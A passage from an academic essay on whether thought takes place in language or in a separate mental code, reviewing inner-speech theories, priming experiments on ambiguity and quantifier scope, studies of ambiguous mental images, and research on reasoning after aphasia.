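Vicente and Martínez-Manrique object that this reverses the original argument. Introspection was supposed to show that people think in sentences, but Carruthers would now have to assume unconscious sentences to explain why introspection doesn't reveal them. The same few words would appear if the complete thought were in mentalese. Carruthers also argued that it is simpler to suppose that conscious and unconscious thoughts are in the same medium, but Vicente and Martínez-Manrique point out that mentalese could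 be that medium. These objections are convincing against an argument from introspection, but much weaker against Dupre, who relies mainly on linguistics and doubts that introspection is a reliable guide to how the mind works.

Carruthers once held that people think in language. In his 2006 book he proposed instead that inner speech makes a thought available to many separate mental systems at once, so the person can think about it further. According to Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, he changed his view because sentences have too many possible meanings to be the contents of thoughts. They believe he needed a fuller argument, and the distinction between strings and structures shows why. If ambiguity were the only problem, he could have kept his earlier view by saying that people think in logical forms. Cases that logical form leaves open, such as "John's car", give him a better reason to abandon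 it.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique develop the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that inner speech is a tool for thinking. They compare it to multiplying by imagining the figures on paper. To work out 47 × 6, a person might multiply 40 by 6, picture "240", multiply 7 by 6 to get 42, and add the two to get 282. The imagined "240" keeps a result available during the rest of the calculation, but it doesn't do the multiplying. Words can similarly keep a thought available for the thinker to examine or return to later. They might also help combine information from different parts of the mind by directing attention to it. Jackendoff suggested a similar role for language in 1997.

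This explains why people talk to themselves even when they already know what they are going to say, and why they need so few words. Someone putting up a shelf may think "long screw first" and know exactly which screw and which hole. Those three words leave out nearly everything the person needs to know, and they would sound the same in their head whether the rest of the instruction was in mentalese or in a logical form of English.

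## What experiments show about the meanings people represent

Inner speech does not reveal what medium people think in, so psychologists have looked for less direct evidence, such as how quickly people recognise a word, which of two pictures they choose, and what they can still work out after brain damage has destroyed their grammar. Most of these experiments study people interpreting somebody else's sentences. They bear on the argument from ambiguity because interpreting a sentence normally produces a thought.

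### Two kinds of bug

In 1979 the psychologist David Swinney played people a story about a man who found spiders, roaches and other bugs in the corner of his room. As they heard "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide quickly whether it was a word. People recognise a word faster if they have just heard a related one, an effect called priming, so their speed shows which meanings are active in their minds. Swinney's listeners recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word such as "sew", although the story had already made it clear that the bugs were insects and not hidden microphones. When the letters appeared three syllables later, they recognised only "ant" faster.

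Listeners seem to look up both meanings of an ambiguous word and, within about a second, drop the one that doesn't fit. They are not aware of doing so. This weakens one kind of support for the argument's first premise, that whatever people think in must be explicit. If a second meaning can come and go unnoticed, people's feeling that they had only one meaning in mind is poor evidence that they did.

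St. John, in *Hitting the Right Pitch*, describes a long-standing controversy over whether the rest of the sentence affects which meanings of an ambiguous word people look up, or only helps them choose one afterwards. *Context Can Constrain Lexical Access* (1986) defends the first view, that a strong enough context limits the listener to a single appropriate sense from the start. The dispute matters less here than it does for theories of reading and listening, because both sides agree that the listener ends up with one sense.

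That result counts against the view that people think in mere sounds. As with "bat", though, it leaves open whether they think in English words, because Swinney's method would give the same result whether listeners were choosing between two English words or two symbols of mentalese.

### Kids in trees and hikers on hills

Scope is a better test, because the two readings of "Every kid climbed a tree" use the same words in the same senses. In *How Do People Construct Logical Form During Language Comprehension?*, Raffray and Pickering (2010) tested whether people who had just understood one such sentence one way would understand the next one the same way.

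Each of the 32 participants read "Every kid climbed a tree" and chose which of two pictures matched it. One picture was wrong on any reading because, for example, it showed children climbing something other than a tree. The other showed either a separate tree for each child or one tree with all the children in it, so choosing it committed the participant to one reading. Next, the participant read "Every hiker climbed a hill" and chose between a picture with a hill for each hiker and one with a single shared hill. Both pictures were correct, so the participant could choose either.

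People chose the separate hills 77% of the time after the separate trees, and 69% of the time after the shared tree. This is a small effect. The first picture changed the choice in only about one trial in thirteen, and most people preferred the separate hills anyway. Three further experiments, with 32, 64 and 64 new participants, used different first sentences:

| First sentence | Chose separate hills after a picture in which "every" governs "a" | Chose separate hills after a picture in which "a" governs "every" |
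|---|---|---|
| Every kid climbed a tree | 77% | 69% |
| A tree was climbed by every kid | 74% | 67% |
| A kid climbed every tree | 74% | 76% |
| Kids like to climb trees | 84% | 85% |

The last sentence contains neither "every" nor "a", so "governs" in its row describes only the pictures, which were the same as in the first experiment. The lack of an effect for this sentence suggests that people were not simply choosing pictures that looked like the previous one.

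These results support the claim that thoughts about scope have parts. The first sentence was about kids and trees and the second about hikers and hills, so people could not have carried over a particular scene. If the mental representation of each reading had no parts, it would be hard to explain why understanding the sentence about kids in one way made it easier to understand the sentence about hikers in a similar way. If the representation has one part for the scope relation and others for the nouns, people could reuse the first part and replace the others.

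The third experiment complicates this. In logical notation, the readings on which "every" governs "a" are:

∀*x* (Kid(*x*) → ∃*y* (Tree(*y*) ∧ Climbed(*x*, *y*)))

∀*x* (Tree(*x*) → ∃*y* (Kid(*y*) ∧ Climbed(*y*, *x*)))

Both formulas begin with ∀ followed by ∃, but the second, for "A kid climbed every tree", did not make the matching reading of the sentence about hikers easier. Raffray and Pickering conclude that people reuse a representation that records both the order of the two quantifiers and which one goes with the climber. The formulas also differ in which quantifier goes with the climber, so the finding is compatible with mentalese, but not with a reasoner that tracks only scope.

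### A habit of looking

Perhaps people reuse a procedure rather than a stored structure. "Every club is above a heart" can mean that a single heart is below all the clubs, but to reach that reading a hearer has to reverse the order of "every" and "a". In "There is a club above every heart", the same reversal leads to the reading with a club for each heart. If hearers reuse the reversal, the one-heart reading of the first sentence should encourage the club-for-each-heart reading of the second. If they reuse the scope relation, with "a" taking scope over "every", it should encourage the one-club reading.

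Chemla and Bott (2015), in *Using structural priming to study scopal representations and operations*, tried this with rows and columns of playing-card suits and other symbols, and analysed data from 73 of the 80 people they recruited. The results favoured the scope relation. For example, people chose the picture in which "every" governs "a" for 73% of sentences like the one about clubs and hearts when the first sentence, which had the opposite word order, had forced that reading, and for 63% when it had forced the other reading.

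However, the layout of the pictures always varied with the scope relation. They showed two even rows of symbols when "every" governed "a", and a column when "a" governed "every". Participants could do well by scanning across for one kind and down for the other, with little thought about the sentences, and they could then scan the next pair in the same way. In 2020, researchers repeated the experiment with 150 people and got much the same result. They then gave 236 others first sentences with "next to", "to the left of" or "to the right of" in place of "above" and "below", which changed the layout of the first pictures but not the scope relations. The effect disappeared. It therefore seems to have come from habits of looking, and the original experiment is not reliable evidence about either scope relations or the act of reversing them.

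### "Each", "every" and "all"

*The logic in language* (Feiman and Snedeker, 2016) strengthens the evidence from kids and hikers by repeating the experiment with the same pictures but other quantifiers. Feiman and Snedeker first measured how people understand each quantifier without priming. Participants chose the picture with separate hills 93% of the time for "Each hiker climbed a hill", but only 2% of the time for sentences like "Three hikers climbed a hill".

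Feiman and Snedeker then ran sixteen versions of the main experiment with 1,834 people, pairing "each", "every", "all of the" or a number in the first sentence with one of the same four in the second. Priming appeared only when both sentences had the same kind of quantifier. For instance, "each" did not prime "every", even though the same pictures had produced priming from "each" to "each". One combination seemed an exception, but the effect vanished when they tested another 241 people. In further experiments, changing the verb made no reliable difference, and a sentence with "four" primed a sentence with "three".

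Pinker suggested that people store sentences with the same meaning in one common form. In simple logical notation, "each", "every" and "all" are written as ∀. If hearers translated the three words into one symbol of mentalese, and priming worked on the translations, then "each" should have primed "every". Feiman and Snedeker's results suggest instead that the representations people reuse reflect differences between English words. This is easier to explain if those representations belong to the grammar of English than if they belong to a code that keeps only the logic.

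Experiments in Dutch have had different results. Dutch has two words for "every", *elke* and *iedere*, and one for "all", *alle*. *Are logical representations quantifier-specific?* (Slim, Lauwers and Hartsuiker, 2021) describes three experiments with 188, 180 and 260 participants. In the first, each person saw only one of the three words in the priming sentences, and *alle* affected how people interpreted *elke* but *iedere* did not. In the second, each person saw all three words in the priming sentences, and every word affected *elke* about equally. The full study, *Revisiting the logic in language* (Slim, Lauwers and Hartsuiker, 2025), adds a fourth experiment and reaches the same conclusion. Priming between different quantifiers was less consistent than priming within one, and more robust when the priming sentences varied, but it was just as strong when it occurred.

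If Slim and colleagues are right, people do translate different words into something like a common form, as Pinker's suggestion requires. But a translation into mentalese should happen whenever someone understands a sentence, and it is not obvious why it should depend on whether they have recently read a variety of sentences.

Other experiments suggest that the common form preserves some differences. In one study, people judged sentences about displays of dots and then estimated the number of dots of the relevant kind. Their estimates were better after sentences with "every" or "all" than after sentences with "each". The researchers propose that this is because "each" leads people to think of the dots one by one, while "every" and "all" lead them to think of a group. A claim about each dot and the same claim about every dot are true in the same situations. An account like Stalnaker's, on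 which the content of a belief is a set of possible situations, therefore needs something extra to explain why the two claims leave people with different information.

The role of the verb is also in doubt. When researchers repeated Feiman and Snedeker's experiment with different verbs on 64 Dutch speakers, they found no priming. They calculated that both experiments had been too small, ran a larger one, and again found stronger priming when the two sentences shared a verb. Knowledge of the world also affects scope. People more often think of several items when they read "Every customer returned an item" than of several diamonds when they read "Every jeweller praised a diamond". So hearers may build a model of a whole event, including how many people and things are involved, rather than a formula with empty places for nouns and verbs. Such a model could still have parts, but it would be closer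 to the maps and charts that some philosophers favour.

### Why priming does not separate thought from grammar

Feiman and Snedeker write that the speaker of an ambiguous sentence "surely knows which meaning she wants to convey", and conclude that people must have a less ambiguous format of representation that comes before speech. Pinker makes the same argument about the headline writer. Feiman and Snedeker assume it in their introduction, but their experiments don't test it, because the participants interpreted sentences rather than producing them.

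The experiments give evidence that readers form distinct representations of the two readings, which bears on Pietroski and Hornstein's question of whether such sentences are ambiguous at all. As Feiman and Snedeker point out, if participants who saw the shared tree had merely thought that every kid climbed some tree or other, and that it happened to be the same one, both kinds of picture should have led to the same thought, with little or no priming. However, seeing two contrasting pictures side by side may have encouraged people to draw a distinction they would not otherwise have drawn.

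The experiments can't show whether the distinct representations are outside grammar. Proponents of mentalese would say that readers translated each sentence into a mentalese formula and then reused part of it, while followers of May would say that readers built one of the English sentence's two logical forms and reused part of that. Both views predict the same choices of pictures. Feiman and Snedeker use the term "logical form" for whatever distinguishes the readings, without taking a side.

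Raffray and Pickering think that people work out who did what to whom before they settle the scope, so logical form cannot be the stage between grammar and meaning that May takes it to be. If they are right, the representation that people reuse is at least partly a representation of meaning. But a defender of grammar could accept this and say that grammar itself assigns the roles of climber and thing climbed.

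In *Monolingual and bilingual logical representations of quantificational scope*, Slim, Lauwers and Hartsuiker (2021) report four experiments in which people who speak Dutch and French used the same scope representations for both languages. A control experiment indicated that similarities between the pictures did not cause this result. The representations therefore can't belong to the grammar of Dutch alone, but they could still be grammatical. Dupre has suggested that all humans may share one I-language (a grammar in the mind) apart from its vocabulary, in which case French and Dutch sentences would have the same logical forms. Slim and colleagues discuss their results in terms of a language-dependent representation, but allow that it might instead be a conceptual model.

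Similar effects occur in children. Viau, Lidz and Musolino (2010) studied four-year-olds, who usually take a sentence like "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" to mean that none of them did. After hearing sentences that could only mean "not every", the children were more willing to accept that reading of the ambiguous sentences. The two kinds of sentence have different word orders, so the children were not simply repeating a pattern of words. Viau and colleagues think the children were reusing "abstract logico-syntactic structures", a phrase that covers both logic and grammar.

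The size of a priming effect is also a poor guide to how much hidden structure a reading has. "Two girls picked three apples" can mean that the girls picked three each or three between them. Some linguists think the first reading contains a silent word like "each", and a 2017 study took the stronger priming of that reading as evidence for the silent word. Marty repeated the experiment in *Plural priming revisited* with a neutral condition that showed which reading people preferred to begin with. Only the less preferred reading had a sizeable effect, whichever reading that was, so the strength of priming reflected people's expectations and not a silent word. Raffray and Pickering's results may have a similar explanation, since they think the less popular reading, with one shared tree, produced the effect. That would not undermine their claim that people distinguish the two readings.

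One result slightly favours the view that the effect belongs to language. In the experiment with "Kids like to climb trees", participants looked at a picture of several children in one tree, and presumably noticed that there was only one. If they think in mentalese, they probably had a thought in which "a" governs "every". Yet this did not affect how they understood the sentence about the hikers. Perhaps only thoughts that come from interpreting sentences produce the effect these experiments detect. Or perhaps the general sentence about what kids like distracted participants from the number of trees. Feiman and Snedeker similarly suggest that such sentences may favour the reading with separate trees strongly enough to hide any effect of the pictures.

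### The maid, the princess and the baby

In all these experiments, participants had to choose a reading because they had to choose a picture. People outside the laboratory don't have to choose a reading. Raffray and Pickering remark that a person can partly understand a sentence with two quantifiers without settling their relative scope.

Benjamin Swets and three colleagues tested a similar possibility for grouping in "Underspecification of Syntactic Ambiguities" (2008). Their participants read sentences word by word or phrase by phrase, at their own pace, including some like these:

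- The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated.
- The son of the princess who scratched himself in public was terribly humiliated.

In the first sentence, either woman could have done the scratching. In the second, "himself" shows that it was the son. Participants who expected only easy questions read the ambiguous sentences faster than the unambiguous ones, even though ambiguity leaves the reader a choice to make. Those who expected questions about who did the scratching read the deciding words more carefully, and the advantage of the ambiguous sentences shrank. Even in this second group, the time people took to answer suggested that they had not always decided while reading who had scratched herself.

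So readers who have no reason to choose between the maid and the princess may not choose. This could mean any of three things:

1. They had a complete but unspecific thought, that one of the two women scratched herself. This would be like the thought that Ann is visiting an aunt, and would not threaten the first premise.
2. They had an incomplete thought, with no part for the person who did the scratching, and used it as it was. This would threaten the first premise.
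3. They had not finished interpreting the sentence, and kept some of its words or grammar in memory in case they needed it.

Reading times alone do not distinguish between these possibilities. Defenders of explicit thought usually appeal to the third, because their premise is about the medium people think in, not every stage of reading. But they need some way to tell when a reader has finished other than checking whether the result is explicit, or the premise would be true by definition.

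A reasonable test is whether people reason with the part of a sentence's meaning that they left unsettled. A reader who answers that the maid was humiliated has used only the clear part of the sentence. It would be a bigger problem for the premise if people drew conclusions that depended on the unsettled part without settling it, which Reyle's logic shows is possible in principle. If people accepted the inference from "Everybody didn't sleep" to "Everybody didn't snore" as quickly as an unambiguous one, and could not say afterwards which reading they had in mind, that would be good evidence that they can reason with underspecified thoughts. The experiment with the maid and the princess was not designed to test this.

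In a 2001 study, Kiel Christianson and three colleagues found that readers can also end up with more than one interpretation. One of their sentences was "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Most readers first assume that Anna dressed the baby, then have to revise this at "spit up", because "the baby" has to be the subject of that verb. On the grammatical reading, Anna was dressing herself. People correctly said yes when asked whether the baby spat up on the bed, but many also said yes when asked whether Anna had dressed the baby.

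The same mistake could have been a sensible guess with another sentence, about a man hunting while a deer ran into the woods, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. Such a guess is less likely with "dressed", because "Anna dressed" without an object means that she put on her own clothes. The question may have encouraged some of the wrong answers by mentioning Anna and the baby together again, but that would not explain why people agreed so readily.

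These readers seem to have believed two things at once, that Anna dressed the baby and that the baby spat up. Each belief is definite, so the readers did not have an ambiguous thought in the sense that matters to the argument. Both beliefs could be true, but one grammatical structure for the sentence could not mean both, since "the baby" would have to be the object of one verb and the subject of the other. The most natural explanation is that the first interpretation stayed in memory after the readers had revised the grammar that led to it.

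This is evidence that people remember more from a sentence than its final grammatical structure. It is weaker evidence against thinking in an I-language, because that view doesn't require both beliefs to come from a single sentence. Readers could have formed a separate sentence in their heads for each belief, "Anna dressed the baby" and "The baby spit up on the bed", and failed to discard the first.

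### Ducks, rabbits and umbrellas

A picture can be ambiguous without any words. The duck-rabbit is a line drawing that can be seen as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other, with the duck's bill as the rabbit's ears. In "Can Mental Images Be Ambiguous?" (1985), Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg showed people the drawing briefly, so that each person saw only one animal, and asked them to form a mental picture of it. The participants had practised with other reversible figures and knew what to look for, but none of them could find the second animal in their mental picture. When they drew the picture from memory, they found the second animal in their own drawing.

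The drawing shows that they had remembered enough of the shape. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image, unlike a drawing, comes with an interpretation. If they are right, Fodor was too quick to argue that images cannot be thoughts because a picture needs a description before it can be true or false. A person who imagines a duck would have a vehicle that is already about a duck. The first premise would then hold for mental images as well as for mentalese, so it would give no reason to think that the vehicle is like a sentence.

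But people can find new interpretations of at least some mental images. In a 1989 study, Ronald Finke, Pinker and Martha Farah asked participants, for example, to imagine a capital D, turn it on its flat side, and put a capital J underneath. Many recognised an umbrella without drawing anything, though nobody had mentioned one.

The two findings may differ because of what the participants had to change. Someone who imagines the D and the J has not yet interpreted the whole and only has to recognise it, while someone who imagines a duck has to give up that interpretation, reverse the front and back of the head, and treat the bill as ears. Mary Peterson and three colleagues showed in "Mental Images Can Be Ambiguous" (1992) that some people can find the second animal in their image when given suitable examples or hints, for instance about treating the back of a head as the front.

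So an image can be separated from its interpretation, although this takes effort. Fodor's argument requires this separability, which makes an image more like a printed headline than Chambers and Reisberg supposed. But the participants' thoughts need not have been ambiguous. At each moment they took the shape to be either a duck or a rabbit, and something in their minds determined which. None of these experiments settles whether that was a mentalese sentence, a label or a way of attending to the shape. Pinker can therefore hold that images are open to reinterpretation and thoughts are not, provided that thoughts involve more than images.

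### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

Research on people who have lost their language bears more directly on the argument's conclusion than on its premises. If people can think without a public language, at least some thought is in another medium, whether or not English is explicit.

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He had great difficulty with grammar but could still reason about causes and about what other people believed. Varley and other colleagues later studied three people who could not use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence. They could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets and subtraction, in which the order of the numbers matters just as the order of the nouns does in "The man killed the lion".

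Brackets mark the grouping that English leaves unmarked in sentences like the one about the keys and the basket. People who had lost the grammar of English could still handle grouping when brackets showed it. This doesn't prove that they mentally represented brackets, since the ones they used were on paper. They had also learned arithmetic years before, when their language was intact, so their skill doesn't show that people could acquire such abilities without language.

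Fedorenko and colleagues review many such cases. People with severe damage to their vocabulary and grammar have solved mathematical problems, reasoned logically and scientifically, found their way around, and worked out what others believe. Some people with brain damage lose both language and other abilities, but Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this to the brain areas concerned lying close together, so the cases that matter are those in which reasoning survives.

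A defender of thinking in language could object that aphasia may destroy only the ability to turn I-language into speech and back, so the man with aphasia might still be thinking in his I-language but be unable to say so. Fedorenko and colleagues have a partial answer. The brain areas they call the language network respond to speech, writing and signing, and are active both when people produce language and when they understand it. They respond to the meanings of words and the structure of sentences, while other areas handle hearing speech sounds and planning mouth movements. If I-language is anywhere in the brain, this network seems the most likely place. Researchers in the relevant studies also checked that their patients' problems affected words and grammar, not just hearing or speaking.

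The review doesn't rule out a second system, elsewhere in the brain, that builds the same kinds of structures for thinking. But proposing one would give up the main attraction of Dupre's hypothesis, which was that a single system handles both language and thought.

Brain imaging provides evidence about people whose language is intact. Researchers locate each person's language network by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without meaningful language, then measure the same areas during other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the network is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds, which activate other networks instead. These findings add to studies of aphasia, which show that people can manage without language but not whether healthy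 speakers normally use it.

In one study the review cites, however, the language network responded when people judged pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. People with severe aphasia did as well as people without brain damage on a judgement task of this kind. Apparently the network can be active during a task that doesn't need it, perhaps because people silently describe what they see. This fits Carruthers's later view that inner speech helps thinking without being its medium.

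Researchers also disagree about schizophrenia. Fedorenko and colleagues list it among conditions that impair thought but spare language, while Hinzen counts it as support for the view that grammar makes human thought possible. They may disagree partly because they focus on different abilities. Fedorenko and colleagues' review is about the basic ability to understand words and build sentences, whereas Hinzen expects more specific grammatical symptoms, which a person might have while still speaking in full sentences.

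Some deaf children whose parents do not sign spend years with little or no access to any language. This harms many aspects of their thinking, and some kinds of reasoning develop late. But according to the review, such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of causes. If so, the medium they reason in did not come from a public language. Someone who believes in an innate I-language will reply that these children have one and lack only the words and pronunciation that a community would have supplied.

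These findings are not evidence for mentalese in particular. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether thinking relies on symbols, on patterns of activity in networks without symbols, or on both. The findings also don't yet cover the kind of thought for which the case for structure is strongest. To test that, experimenters would have to find out whether a person with severe aphasia can distinguish the thought that every hiker climbed some hill or other from the thought that they all climbed the same hill. Sorting pictures would not be enough, because anyone can do that by counting the hills. The person would have to know that each hiker had climbed a hill without knowing which hill, and act differently on learning that they had all climbed the same one.
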